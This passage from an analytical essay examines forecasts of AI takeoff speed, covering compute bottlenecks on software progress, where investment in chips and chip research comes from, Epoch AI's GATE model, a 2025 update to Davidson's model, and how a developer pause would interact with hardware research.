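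The main objection is that software research also needs computation. Researchers have to train trial systems to find out which ideas work, and beyond a certain point they may need more chips to go faster. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, calls this one of the strongest objections. In his longer report, Davidson lowered his probability of a software-only acceleration from about 85% to 65% because of such limits. He also lowered the efficiency gain he expected, from a factor of about 100,000 to between 100 and 1,000.

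If the objection is right, hardware research matters more again, but chip production probably benefits more at first because it can get chips to developers sooner than research can.

### Where the investment comes from

Davidson sets the growth rates by hand, so all of these results assume that investment rises at wake-up. A sceptic could object that companies invest when they expect a profit, and that AI could create enormous value without earning its developers much. If several companies offer AI that translates as well as a person, competition will push the price down towards the cost of running it. Customers then get most of the benefit, and the developers have less reason to pay for better chips.

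Davidson concedes that his model leaves out the incentives to invest. He also accepts that automated tasks will receive a smaller share of total spending, although he expects the economy to grow. He argues that supply will limit spending more than incentives will. When he wrote, nobody could have spent $100 billion on AI chips, because Nvidia's data-centre business earned only about $10 billion a year. He made the same argument about software researchers, who would take time to find and train whatever the pay.

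Companies have since spent several times that amount on data centres, but far less on chip research, whose benefits they would have to share with competitors. The objection is therefore weak for spending on chips but stronger for chip research.

Epoch AI's *GATE* model deals with part of this problem by calculating investment instead of assuming it. According to Epoch AI's post announcing the model, investment is chosen by a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy. The planner divides output between consumption and investment, and computation between training AI and running it, to make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime.

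In this model, investment rises when better AI would increase future consumption enough to justify consuming less now. If AI turned out to be less useful, or hardware progress slowed, the planner would invest less, but Davidson's growth rates would stay the same unless someone changed them.

GATE's adjustment costs also make fast expansion expensive. In a common textbook version, the extra cost rises with the square of the speed, so spreading an expansion over two years instead of one cuts each year's extra cost to a quarter and halves the total. The planner therefore builds up capital gradually even when returns are very high, much as chip companies have to wait for clean rooms and scanners.

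Unlike a company, a social planner counts benefits that go to customers and competitors, so investment in GATE could be higher than any real company would choose. Governments, however, might invest more than the planner because they fear falling behind a rival state. GATE therefore addresses the complaint that investment doesn't respond to incentives, but not the complaint that developers might be unable to profit from AI. Its adjustment costs apply to capital, while the hardest part of expanding chip research may be finding experienced people.

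Epoch AI cautions that GATE's numerical predictions are unreliable. In a review published by Epoch AI, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt calls the model's parameters "very different from what I think is likely". He also found them less intuitive to set than those on the website for Davidson's model. These criticisms don't undermine the basic approach, but they are a good reason not to replace Davidson's 17% with a number from GATE.

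### The 2025 update of Davidson's model

A 2025 update to the model's inputs moved the forecast date for full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. Two changes account for most of the shift. One is the growth rate of effective compute, which had been about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. Correcting this rate alone moves the date to late 2034.

The update also assumes that the best systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. If so, full automation should need much less compute than Davidson thought, and the update lowers the requirement by a factor of 5,000. This change alone moves full automation to 2032, and the two changes together move it to late 2028. The figure of 2030 is an average across scenarios that range from 2026 to 2035.

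The forecast depends heavily on the 2.5% figure, which is a judgement. Tests show AI matching people on programming and research tasks that take a few hours, but there is no agreed way to convert such results into a share of all research work.

In hardware research, the update changed only the growth rate before wake-up. It raised that rate, for both people and equipment, to match the rate after wake-up, so wake-up no longer speeds up their growth. The change was meant to make the model reproduce recent hardware efficiency improvements of 35 to 60% a year.

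Because of the lag, research growing at 17% would raise FLOP per dollar at a continuous rate of 26% at first and 44% after five years, which is close to the observed continuous rates of 30 to 47%. But chip companies' spending suggests that research inputs grew by 2 to 5% a year before the AI boom and by 7 to 10% in 2026. The update therefore probably gets chip progress about right by assuming too much research growth, so its fit with observed progress is not evidence that the field has grown at 17%.

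The earlier date also doesn't show that faster hardware research brings full automation much closer, because the update doesn't give a separate result for that change. It does give a separate result for spending on chips. If the share of world output spent on computation grows by 40% a year after wake-up instead of 19%, takeoff comes only about four months sooner. Chip research could have a larger or smaller effect, but this result shows that even a large change in one kind of investment can matter little when other factors are growing quickly.

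The scenarios behind the average also rely less on the model than they appear to. Their year-by-year figures come from fixed trends in spending and software, with allowances for slower growth later and for help from AI near the end. They leave out most of the feedback between better chips and more capable AI, so they can't be used to test the 17% figure.

### If developers pause

Davidson's personal estimates exclude unusually large efforts to slow AI, such as delaying a system's release by more than six months because of the danger it poses. A pause in training would lengthen takeoff directly. It would also make hardware research more important, because chips would keep improving while the largest training run stayed the same size.

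For example, if training stopped for two years while FLOP per dollar grew at 26% a year, developers could afford runs about 1.7 times as large afterward without spending more. If hardware research had already been growing at 17% a year for ten years, the runs could be about 3.5 times as large. A pause that also stopped developers from selling AI could have the opposite effect, because chip companies would expect lower sales and might cut their research, as they did after the mergers of the 2010s.
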